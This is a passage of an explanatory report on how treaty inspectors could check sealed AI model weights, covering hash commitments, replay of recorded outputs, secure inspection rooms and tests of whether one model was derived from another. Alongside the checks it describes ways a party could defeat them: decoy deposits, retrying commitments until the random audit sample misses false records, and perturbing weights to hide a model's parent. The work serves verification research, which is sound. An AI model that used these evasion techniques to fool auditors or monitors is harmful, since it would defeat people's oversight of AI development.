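# What unsealed model weights could prove about a suspected AI treaty violation

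## What the examiner has in hand and what a treaty might forbid

An international treaty limiting AI development would need a way to check that its parties comply. One idea, modeled on escrow, is for each developer to deposit a sealed copy of its model with a custodian that all parties accept. Inspectors would open the copy only if one party accused another of cheating. No such treaty appears to be in force, but many of the tests inspectors would run already exist because companies and researchers have needed them for other purposes, such as resolving disputes over whether one firm built its model from another's.

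In a hypothetical case, a government declares a training run of 8 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, a little under a treaty ceiling of 10^24. Some months later, a rival's thermal imagery of the data centre suggests that the chips ran about three times as long as that figure implies. The accused government (the inspected party) denies it. The custodian unseals the copy of the model's weights, and the examiner, whoever the treaty authorises to test the copy, receives a storage device holding about a terabyte of numbers.

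### The file and what comes with it

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns a passage of text into a score for every fragment of text that might come next. At each step the computer multiplies incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, which determine what the model does. Large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. At 16 bits each, 500 billion weights take up one terabyte.

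The developer starts with random weights, runs text through the network, measures how badly it predicted each next fragment, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of fragments of broad text and code. Fine-tuning, which the treaty drafts discussed below call post-training, comes afterwards. It uses shorter rounds on selected examples, or trial and error with rewards, to teach the model to follow instructions, reason at length or refuse some requests. Both stages change the same weights, and the examiner has only the net result, with no dates and no visible boundary between the stages.

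During a long training run, developers save copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, partly so that they don't lose weeks of work if hardware fails. The final model is the checkpoint at which the developer stopped training.

To run the weights, the examiner also needs the configuration and the tokenizer. The configuration is a short file that gives the number of layers, their width and how they connect. The tokenizer is a table that assigns a number to each fragment of text. If the configuration is missing, a specialist can work out most of it, because a weights file normally labels each block of numbers with a name and a shape. A missing tokenizer is a bigger problem, because the weights include one row of numbers for each fragment in the vocabulary, but nothing in them identifies which fragment a given row stands for.

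A fuller deposit would add earlier checkpoints, the code that runs the model, and the optimizer state (running averages that the training software keeps for every weight, which a developer needs to resume an interrupted run). An even fuller one would add a training transcript, the record of data, code and settings from which someone could re-run the training. A treaty would have to list which of these belong in the deposit. The final weights alone show the examiner the result of training, and a series of checkpoints also shows some of the stages that led to it.

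The last item, the commitment, may not be in the deposit at all. It is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. In the widely used SHA-256 standard, the fingerprint is 64 characters long. Changing a single digit of a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. A developer can therefore lodge the 64 characters on the day it finishes a model without disclosing anything about the model. Once the weights are unsealed, anyone with the file can recompute the fingerprint and compare. A match shows that the file existed by that day and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the developer ever used the file, because a developer can just as easily commit to a decoy.

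### Rules that a model could break

What the examiner should look for depends on what the treaty forbids. The most detailed public proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Each operation is roughly one multiplication or addition. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither.

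These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, four and five times the ceiling. Both were openly downloadable models of 2025, and neither was among the most expensive systems of its time. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for caution. Nobody knows at what scale training produces a dangerous model, and a ceiling set too high could do immense damage. Algorithms and data also keep improving, so training with 10^24 FLOP will produce a more capable model in a few years than it did in 2025. They consider the numbers negotiable.

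Enforcement works mainly through hardware. The coalition locates the world's AI chips, tracks new ones and monitors what they do. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister text, covers the models themselves. It is an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters say that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that their numbers are best guesses. *Article IV* sets the same thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and adds a ceiling of 10^23 for post-training. A party must report any run between the two thresholds before it starts, hand over all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and give staff of a new international agency supervised access to all the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead. The party must also supply checkpoints,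 including the final model, when the agency asks for them.

That clause falls short of a sealed deposit because the agency gets its copies on request and can examine them immediately. The drafters also left the details of monitoring to an annex they did not write, so the text does not specify how many checkpoints a party must provide, in what format, or who keeps them. The clause covers only declared runs, so a model trained in secret leaves nothing in escrow. Inspectors who open a deposit can therefore expose a false declaration about a model the party admits to having, or link that model to another they obtained some other way. They cannot use the deposit to detect a program unconnected to the declared model.

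These rules raise six questions for the examiner, and the hypothetical case shows why each matters. The most basic is whether the file is the right model, because a party that trained a larger model than it declared has good reason to deposit a smaller one.

Whether a training run is lawful also depends on what the developer started from and when. The annotated draft counts as post-training any run that follows a model's pretraining, and also any training on a model that existed before the treaty took effect. The declared 8 × 10^23 FLOP would be lawful for a model trained from random numbers, but eight times over the limit for one that continued from existing weights. A model of DeepSeek-R1's size would be lawful if its developer finished it the day before the treaty took effect, and a violation if the developer began it the day after. The numbers in the file could be identical in both cases,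 which is a strong argument for collecting commitments to all existing models on the first day.

The third question is whether anyone altered the model after the declaration. The draft lets parties conduct runs below 10^22 FLOP without oversight, so a small secret round of fine-tuning would not in itself breach Article IV. It would matter because it might add or hide an ability in a model that the agency had already examined.

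The fourth is how much compute the training took, which examiners can try to estimate from the size of the model and the amount of data it probably saw. The draft counts operations either in the number format actually used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a change of format cannot shrink the total. This complicates the estimate, because the saved file may not be in the format used for training. Some of the compute that counts may also leave no trace in the weights, since the draft's definition of a training run includes large searches over settings, and a developer can delete the losing candidates. A total above 10^24 FLOP is not automatically a breach, because the agency's Executive Council can authorise exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for medical technology for instance. An unauthorised excess is enough for a finding, though, and examiners do not also have to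 prove that the training was dangerous, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence.

The remaining questions concern data and capabilities. Article IV requires the party to show the agency all the data beforehand but doesn't list forbidden data, so the possible breach is a mismatch between what the party showed and what it used. The draft is even vaguer on capabilities, letting the agency pause a run if monitoring turns up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". A usable treaty would need to name specific capabilities, since neither an examiner nor an accused government can do much with "worrisome". Capabilities are still worth examining separately from compute. If training at a given scale yields more capable models every year, a model can stay well below the compute ceiling and still be able to do what the ceiling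 was meant to prevent.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No government has signed up to anything like this, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. The nearest thing is the talks between the United States and China. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in Washington later that month on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other and on further talks, which the White House said would take place by November.

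Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected only a mechanism for reporting incidents, not comprehensive governance of AI. One of them, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents at home. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would not give either side access to the other's models.

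It is uncertain whether the November round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave the 27th as the confirmed date. Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote of the talks as still to come in a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. No public account of a session on the 27th, or of any result, has come to light.

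The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Donald Trump told NBC that both leaders thought some minimum limits on superintelligence would be good, but when asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). A day later, Bessent said the two had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An examiner would therefore have no text to apply and no right to obtain a weights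 file.

Outside inspection is a little further along in the United States, where leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September. They have promised to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Auditors hired by a company under a voluntary accord are very different from inspectors who answer to a rival state.

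### How much a test result is worth

If a treaty existed, the examiner's report would have to convince governments that distrust each other. If the agency concludes that a declared run broke the treaty, the annotated draft requires it to give every party enough information to judge for itself. Few of the available tests give a plain yes or no, so the report would have to include each test's error rate.

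Two quantities are the main measures of how strongly a test result supports an accusation. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases in which a test signals a violation. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the accusation is true than if it is false. For example, a test for whether a developer built one model from another might come back positive for 80 of 100 models that were built that way and for 1 of 100 with independent origins. The false-positive rate is then 1%, and the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 80% divided by 1%, or 80.

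A ratio of 80 multiplies the odds that held before the test by 80, so the probability after a positive result depends on how probable the accusation already was. If other evidence had made it 10% probable, the odds were 1 to 9, and a positive result raises them to 80 to 9, a probability of about 90%. If the accusation was a hunch with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the same result raises it only to about 7%. The two governments will probably never agree on the starting probability. They have a better chance of agreeing on the ratio, because both can run the test on models whose history they know.

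Few such models exist, however, so even a clean record on them leaves the false-positive rate uncertain. Suppose the examiner tries the test on 30 independent models and none tests positive. The true false-positive rate could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence). The likelihood ratio might then be as low as 8, which would raise the probability of the accusation from 10% to a little under 50%. The inspected party's experts would certainly raise this valid objection.

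In the following chapters, a result can bear on a claim in four ways. It establishes the claim if it would be very unlikely were the claim false, as a matching hash establishes that nobody has changed the file since the commitment. It supports the claim if the likelihood ratio is clearly above 1 but an innocent explanation remains, as with the positive result above. It is uninformative if it would be about equally probable whether or not the claim were true, as may be the case when a model fails a weapons chemistry test and its developer could have trained it to fail. It counts against the claim if the ratio is below 1. A negative result on the imaginary test, for example, has a ratio of about 0.2 and would lower a 10% suspicion to roughly 2%, which is not low enough to rule out a violation.

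Each label applies to one result paired with one claim. For example, a matching hash establishes the file's integrity but not how many FLOP were used to produce it.

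## Checking that the opened weights are the model under suspicion

The examiner first has to check whether the terabyte of data on the storage device is the file that the accused government committed to, which takes minutes with a hash. The examiner then has to check whether that government actually used the model. This requires records of the model in operation, and the result can be no more reliable than those records.

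### Recomputing the hash

The examiner recomputes the file's fingerprint and compares it with the commitment. An ordinary server can process a terabyte in about 15 minutes. Most problems at this stage are clerical. Saving the same weights in another format, or splitting them into a different number of files, changes the fingerprint even though the model computes exactly the same thing. A treaty should therefore specify the file format. The commitment should also cover the configuration and the tokenizer. Otherwise, a party could hand over genuine weights with a doctored tokenizer, and the model would fail every later test of its abilities.

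A mismatch alone proves little, since the inspected party can resolve it by finding a file that matches. If the party produces no such file, it has either lost the model or is withholding it, and the treaty would need a rule for that.

A match shows that the file is unchanged, but not what the developer used it for. In *Seal, Then Sample*, a paper on proving that a company ran the model its customers paid for, Lim and Yong (2026) note that a commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name". A government could train a large model, commit to a small one and give both the same name. A match also cannot rule out the existence of other models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), splits verification into checking that declared models and outputs came about as claimed and checking that there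 is no undeclared large-scale computing. A hash helps only with the first. In the hypothetical case, the extra chip time might have gone into a second model, and the deposited weights would still match.

Next the examiner loads the weights and tries some prompts. Coherent answers rule out a wrong tokenizer and a file of random numbers, which could also pass a hash check. The examiner can also compare the model's scores on public tests with those the developer published, but a match is weak evidence because many models of similar ability score about the same.

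### Replaying recorded outputs

To check that the opened weights are those of the model in service, the examiner needs records of the service's output, for instance from network taps in the data centre. A useful record contains the prompt, the answer, the sampling settings and the seed. A language model picks each token (a fragment of text) partly at random, using numbers that a formula generates from the seed, so anyone with the seed can generate the same numbers again.

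The examiner feeds the prompt and the recorded answer through the deposited weights and checks whether the model would have chosen each recorded token. A match throughout a long answer is strong evidence against an unrelated model. If an unrelated model had a 90% chance of matching each token, its chance of matching all of a 600-token answer would be 0.9^600, or about 3.5 in 10^28. A slightly altered copy of the same model would match far more often, so to detect one the examiner also has to compare the numbers the model uses to choose each token.

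Running the right weights again does not always reproduce the original output, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends partly on how many requests the server is processing together (the batch size). The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times, and occasionally a different token.

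To measure how load changes a model's answers, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-weight Llama model one at a time and then again under load. The first few hundred tokens were typically identical, and some answers matched for all 512. After the first difference, however, the two versions usually had almost nothing in common, since each new token depends on the ones before it. Feeding the recorded answer back in solves this part of the problem, because the examiner's model then continues from the recorded text at every position, and a difference at one position does not carry over to later ones.

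A developer can remove the remaining rounding differences by forcing the chips to add in a fixed order, but this slows the system. Gond and colleagues found that throughput in a widely used server program fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415 when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed reproducible output. Few governments would sign a treaty that reduced their data centres' capacity this much.

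Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that the developer can leave its servers as they are and write down how they did the arithmetic. Cankaya works at MIRI, which also published the proposed agreement. He ran models repeatedly in two standard programs, on several kinds of Nvidia chip, and got identical results down to the last bit whenever he held the conditions fixed. The service would have to record five things:

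- the model of chip;
- the exact weights, in the number format used in service;
- how the developer divided the model among chips;
- the software versions, including any custom routines;
- the batch size at each step.

The first four rarely change while a service is running, and the fifth is a single integer. The content of the other requests in a batch made no difference in any of his experiments, so the examiner doesn't need other users' text. The only real randomness came from a routine for decompressing certain models stored as integers, in which parallel threads add to a running total in whatever order they finish. A Qwen model's output varied from run to run with this routine but was identical every time with another, so a treaty could ban the routine.

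The examiner may not have the inspected party's chips, or may not trust any that others supply. Cankaya therefore wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of the Nvidia hardware. On a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the program reproduced all of the roughly 71 million intermediate numbers he checked in one attention layer, a part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones.

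This is the best result available for exact replay, but it has limits. The emulated model is less than a hundredth the size of the hypothetical deposit. The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most frontier systems are of this type, although results from several such models repeated exactly on real chips. On one recent chip, very short inputs triggered a proprietary routine that the emulator could not match. Cankaya tested only running models, so his result does not allow an examiner to re-run training.

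The last limit matters less here than elsewhere because comparing a deposit with recorded outputs requires only inference. A reader of Cankaya's online draft of a wider inspection system objected that exact replay would force developers to freeze and revalidate their whole software stack forever. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already behaves deterministically, and the reader then dropped the objection for inference but maintained it for training.

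The replay takes a modest amount of computation. Cankaya counts about two operations per active weight for each token. Replaying 300 answers of 6,000 tokens each, including prompts, on a model that uses all 500 billion of its weights would take about 1.8 × 10^18 operations. One current server processor would need about 31 hours at the speed he assumes. He expects emulating the rounding to multiply the work by at least ten, so it would take one processor at least 13 days or so, or 13 processors at least a day.

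### How many replays are enough

Suppose 1% of the recorded outputs came from another model, the examiner picks records at random, and the check is exact. With 300 picks, the examiner has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one output from the other model. This holds whether the service has recorded a million answers or a trillion, as long as the sample is a tiny share of the total.

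Smaller shares need more replays, in proportion. Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the draft just mentioned, gives these chances:

| Random exact replays | Chance of catching a 1% share | Chance of catching a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% |

The answers picked for re-running must be independent, so the examiner should draw each one from a different batch. In his paper on exact replay, Cankaya estimates that re-running 50 batches of 64 answers, 3,200 in all, would have a 96% chance of catching false records that make up 0.1% of the total. That estimate assumes the false records are scattered singly. But every request in a batch passes through the same weights, so a substituted model would answer whole batches. The effective sample is then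 only 50, and the probability of catching the substitution falls to about 5%.

A secret model that only a few engineers use could easily account for only one in 10,000 recorded outputs, in which case 300 replays would catch it about 3% of the time. If its outputs never enter the records, replays can't find it.

### When replay is only approximate

If the records lack the batch sizes, or the service ran on chips that nobody can emulate, the examiner has to decide how much disagreement is innocent. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this situation in *DiFR*. The software they studied adds a random number, fixed by the seed, to the model's score for each candidate token and picks the token with the highest total. The examiner repeats the calculation and measures the gap between the highest total and the recorded token's total. The gap is zero when the recorded token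 is also the examiner's top token, as it was for over 98% of tokens in honest replays. A single gap is weak evidence, so the test averages many of them and compares the result with averages from honest runs on various chips.

With the threshold set so that about 1% of honest samples would fail, the test separated a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest runs came from a mixture of chips, the simple average could not reliably detect a small change in the sampling settings of a 30-billion-weight Qwen model. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version in which the service saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal state as it runs. This version needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit copy, but the developer has to set up the fingerprinting in advance.

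False positives change the sampling arithmetic. If each of 300 replays has a 1% chance of failing an innocent record, an honest party will fail at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, the same 95% as before. A single failure, which is conclusive in an exact check, would be uninformative here. The examiner could instead require at least six failures. An honest party would reach six about 8% of the time, and a party that used another model for 1% of its outputs would do so about 55% of the time, assuming the test catches every substituted answer. The likelihood ratio is about 7, which supports the accusation but would raise a suspicion of 10% only to about 43%.

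Pooling more tokens in each replay lowers the false-positive rate. If the records are complete enough, it is better to use the approximate test as a screen and repeat every failure exactly. Readers of Cankaya's draft objected that frequent false alarms let a cheater hide among them and get inspectors used to dismissing anomalies. They were discussing software that judges whether a use of AI is permitted, but the objection applies equally to approximate replay, and repeating failures exactly also addresses it.

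### Deposits and records designed to mislead

The simplest fraud is to commit to a decoy model and deposit its weights, so that the hash matches. If the examiner's records come from equipment that the party does not control, the decoy will fail almost every replay, so a handful of replays will expose it. If the party wrote the records itself, it can run the decoy for a while, log everything accurately and pass. Karvonen and colleagues describe an easier way to fool methods that check only a model's internal state. The provider takes text from any source, runs the claimed model over it and hands over a consistent fingerprint. Lim and Yong likewise note that proving a computation on the registered copy of a model is no evidence that the original service ran that model. A replay therefore proves little unless the examiner knows who made the record and when.

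A half-finished model is harder to detect than a decoy. In the hypothetical case, the developer could have lodged the checkpoint saved at 8 × 10^23 FLOP, then continued training to 2.4 × 10^24. Everything in the deposit would agree with the declaration, since the declared amount of training did produce the file. Replays could expose the fraud because they would match the records until the later version entered service and fail from then on, so the examiner should spread the sample over the whole period of use. Ordinary model updates would also make replays fail from a particular day, so the party needs to have lodged a commitment for each version it released. Cankaya's system overview suggests a rule that developers commit to every checkpoint, during and after training. With a schedule agreed in advance, a missing checkpoint in the middle of a run would leave a visible gap. A run that continued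 in secret after its declared end would leave no gap, and if nobody outside the developer ever used the resulting model, neither the hash nor the replays would reveal it.

Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, is a likely source of false accusations. A developer may deposit 16-bit weights and serve a 4-bit copy. The hash of the served file will differ and exact replay will fail, though the two are in an ordinary sense the same model. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 95% of tokens often still matched after minor changes like this, so a small, steady disagreement across all records suggests a converted copy, whereas an unrelated model would disagree much more. Differences in number format remain clear even when the examiner replays the records on a different chip. Cankaya found that the difference between two common 4-bit formats was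 more than 20 times as large as the difference due to the chip, although the effect of changing the batch size could not be distinguished from noise. The examiner can settle the matter by asking for the conversion recipe, applying it to the deposited weights and replaying the records. An exact match would explain the discrepancy.

The same approach works for a merged copy, which a developer makes by averaging the weights of several models or by folding a small set of fine-tuned adjustments into the main file. If the examiner has the original files and the merging procedure, they can repeat the merge and compare the results. If the party refuses to supply them, the examiner must rely on ancestry tests instead, which look for signs that one set of weights was derived from another.

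Finally, the inspected party may try to influence which records the examiner sees. Karvonen and colleagues describe a provider that behaves properly only on the type of request that outsiders can easily check, and runs an inferior model for the rest. To prevent this, the party must commit to all its records before the examiner chooses some at random. Lim and Yong studied a design that derives the random choice from the party's own commitment by a public formula. A cheat can then alter the commitment slightly, see which records the formula picks, and repeat until it picks no false ones. They measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on a small model. If 1% of records are false and 300 are drawn, about one draw in 20 contains no false records, so at that speed the search would take about a quarter of a second. Lim and Yong recommend that the auditor supply the random number only after an independent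 service has accepted a single, final commitment. The party must not get a new draw by retrying, and the treaty also needs a rule for a party that sees the selection and then refuses to produce the records.

### Examining the weights without leaking them

Opening a model to a rival's experts exposes one of the inspected party's most valuable secrets. To limit this risk, the owner could keep the weights in its own building and store only their hash abroad. But the owner could then destroy the file or refuse to produce it. Depositing the weights with a custodian prevents this.

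Wherever the file is kept, the examiner needs a room that the file cannot leave. Cankaya's system overview contains the most detailed public sketch of such a room. It is a working draft, and he asks readers to find its faults. He designed the room for auditing records inside a working data centre, but it would also suit an opened deposit. Because he assumes that neither government will ever trust the other's chips, the room contains at least three small computer clusters from separate supply chains, with one trusted by the inspected party, one by the examiner's side and one by a third party. An air gap isolates the room from every other network.

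Data enters through one-way optical links. Passive splitters, made of fused strands of glass that both sides can inspect under a microscope, send an identical copy to each of the three clusters, which do the replay independently. If a cluster needs a fast commercial chip that the cluster's owner does not fully trust, it gives the chip the inputs but withholds the recorded answer, so a compromised chip can't copy it.

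The clusters compare results, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. The inspected party's equipment then converts the outgoing light signal to electricity and back to light, which erases anything hidden in its timing or wavelength. The examiner's side checks that the message is unchanged. The verdict should be as short as possible, perhaps no more than a pass or the hashes of the records that failed.

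Cankaya separates three ways a check can go wrong. If the party cannot produce data that matches a committed hash, it has failed outright. If the data matches but the replay does not, the cause may be a false description of the hardware, a technical fault or a different model, and the examiner has to investigate. If the clusters' results differ, nothing leaves the room and the mismatch needs investigating. This last rule also gives the examiner's side a way to leak information, since a machine rigged to cause mismatches could signal one bit with each one. The two governments would have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

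In arms control, researchers have built broadly similar systems that analyse radiation from a nuclear warhead and show inspectors only a yes or no. But for AI, Baker and colleagues still list small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure among the unsolved engineering problems, and Cankaya's draft does not settle how to power the room or safely load software into it.

Cryptographic proofs might one day remove the need for the room. Lim and Yong produced a proof about one run of a 70-billion-weight Llama model in 1,259 seconds, and a verifier without the weights checked it in 46 seconds. But the proof covered only five of the 163 pieces into which they divided the computation, so it would have about a 2% chance of catching a single false piece in the middle. It also applied to a fixed-point conversion of the model. In their separate test of such conversions, the converted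 model and the original agreed on the most likely next token only about 85% of the time. Lim and Yong also do not claim that the proofs keep the weights secret.

Matching hashes and replaying records require only a pass-or-fail result. Later tests, which look for hidden fine-tuning or dangerous abilities, require the examiner to run their own programs on the weights and read the results. The more numbers leave the room, the more of the model a dishonest examiner could hide in them.

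## Testing whether the model was built from another model

A matching hash and successful replays show the examiner which model the government used, but not how the government made it. The declared 8 × 10^23 FLOP is lawful only if training started from random weights. The government might instead have continued training a secret model. A hidden first stage of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP would account for all the extra chip time suggested by the rival's imagery.

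A government could also tell the opposite lie and claim that a new model it trained from scratch is a light fine-tune of one it finished before the treaty took effect, since a light fine-tune would need no approval. A resemblance between the two models would then clear the government, and the lack of one would count against it.

To test ancestry, the examiner compares the deposited weights with those of other models, such as public models, earlier deposits, or a copy that a defector brought out. This requires both models' weights, so it cannot identify a parent whose weights the examiner does not have.

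### Why a plain comparison is easy to defeat

Two developers who train the same design from different random starting weights end up with different final weights, even if they use the same data, but fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little. The simplest test therefore computes the cosine similarity of the two models' weights, which is the sum of the products of corresponding weights divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Identical lists give 1, and unrelated lists that average zero give about 0. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a similarity of about 0.99 between Meta's LLaMA-2 7B and its chat version, and 0.09 between LLaMA-2 and OpenLLaMA, which other developers trained independently to the same design.

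This comparison can fail because the order of many numbers in the file is arbitrary. A language model contains layers with thousands of internal units, and a developer can renumber those units without changing the model's outputs. The two files then no longer line up. Thakur and Khoury shuffled the units in fine-tuned versions of four public models, and the cosine fell by more than 93% each time. A government could hide a model's parent the same way with a short program.

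### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury's own test, published in August 2026, relies on the residual connection, a feature of nearly all current language models, and does not depend on the order of the units. The model is a stack of blocks that pass along a list of numbers for each token (4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B), and each block adds a correction to the list. Part of the correction comes from a feed-forward layer, which multiplies the list by a matrix W_in to get a longer list (11,008 numbers), applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a matrix W_out to get back to 4,096.

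The examiner starts by multiplying the two matrices together, ignoring the nonlinear function:

M = W_out × W_in

The result is a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Each entry measures roughly how strongly one number entering the layer affects one number leaving it. Renumbering the internal units reorders the columns of W_out and the rows of W_in in the same way, so the product doesn't change. It also doesn't change if a developer doubles the weights going into a unit and halves those coming out.

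The next step removes what all trained networks have in common. During training, the diagonal of M (the entries that link each number to itself) drifts towards a shared value, usually a negative one. Thakur and Khoury suggest that this happens because W_in and W_out are two ends of one correction and training adjusts them together, though they call this a plausible mechanism and not a proven cause. A network they trained without residual connections did not develop the pattern. Since independent models share it, the pattern is no evidence of ancestry, and a test that used it alone did slightly worse than guessing. The examiner therefore subtracts the average of the diagonal from each diagonal entry:

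R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

In an invented example, model A has the rows (−5, 1) and (0, −3), and model B has the rows (−3, 2) and (1, −5). Their cosine similarity is 0.87, which suggests the models are related. Both diagonals average −4. Subtracting that average from each diagonal entry changes A to (−1, 1) and (0, 1) and B to (1, 2) and (1, −1), and the cosine similarity falls to exactly zero. The correction is smaller in real networks. In Thakur and Khoury's small test models, it cut the average similarity of independent pairs from 0.027 to 0.0015.

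The examiner then computes the cosine similarity between every block of one model and every block of the other, pairs the blocks so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and averages over the pairs. This average is the lineage score.

To set a threshold, the examiner also scores the reference model against n independently trained models of the same shape and takes the highest score. A suspect that scores above the threshold counts as related. If the suspect is just another independently trained model, it is as likely as any of the others to have the top score, so the chance of a false accusation is at most 1/(n + 1).

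### How well the signatures work

Thakur and Khoury tried the method on language models they had trained themselves, with about 30 million weights each, and on public 7-billion-weight models:

| Model compared with its reference | Lineage score |
|---|---|
| Small model, compressed to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
| Small model, trained further on the same data | 0.980 |
| Small model, up to 70% of weights deleted (lowest score) | 0.855 |
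| Small model, independently trained (average) | 0.003 |
| Vicuna, a fine-tune of LLaMA-2 | 0.996 |
| LLaMA-2 chat version | 0.995 |
| Code Llama, LLaMA-2 with long further training on code | 0.336 |
| OpenLLaMA, independently trained | 0.0004 |
| Six other independent models of LLaMA-2's shape | within 0.00005 of zero |

The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, was 1.0 on the small models. Guessing would give 0.5. The method also sorted all ten public models correctly. According to the paper's text, all seven independent models scored below 0.00005, but its list of scores gives OpenLLaMA eight times that. This inconsistency does not affect the sorting, because even Code Llama scored more than 800 times higher than OpenLLaMA.

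The calibration used seven independent models from just five developers, which guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most 1/8, or 12.5%. The huge gap between the scores is far more persuasive, but converting it into an error rate requires assumptions about how unrelated models behave. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would take 99 independent models of the same shape, and there may be none for the deposit of 500 billion weights.

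Code Llama's score also shows that further training weakens the signature. Nobody has measured how far it falls after a run many times longer than the one that produced the parent, so a score near zero would not rule out a very heavily retrained descendant. A score of 0.3 would still be strong evidence of shared ancestry.

A developer can also deliberately weaken the signature. Thakur and Khoury adjusted the weights of a small network to lower its score while keeping its behaviour as close as possible to the original. Lowering the score to that of an unrelated network raised the network's error by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below that level raised the error by 12%. They tested only one design, so the increase for a frontier model is unknown, but many governments would accept a 1.5% increase to hide a violation. Changing the model's width or number of layers is even simpler, because the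 test then returns "incompatible".

Finally, the score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first or whether both descend from a third. An accuser who has seen the opened weights could therefore modify them slightly and present the result as an older model that the accused must have copied. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tried to infer the direction of descent from the models' behaviour. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and later versions inherit some of the increase. In 25 family trees that they built, their main method found the right parent 74% of the time with the training examples and 56% with other examples of the same kind. Random guessing in a tree of seven models would be right about 17% of the time. The method is too weak to support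 an accusation between states. A commitment lodged before the accused model existed would settle which model came first with far less argument.

### Graded verdicts and merged models

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a public tool of the same name that combines several older fingerprints. It reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-weight model, which takes up about 15 GB. A formula chooses which weights to read from the type of matrix and its layer, so the tool samples two models of the same shape at exactly the same positions. It then compares four things:

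- how the spread (standard deviation) of the weights changes from layer to layer;
- the scale factors that the model uses to keep its internal numbers in range;
- the cosine similarity of about half a million sampled weights for each type of matrix;
- the largest singular values of some matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input and do not change when a developer renumbers the units.

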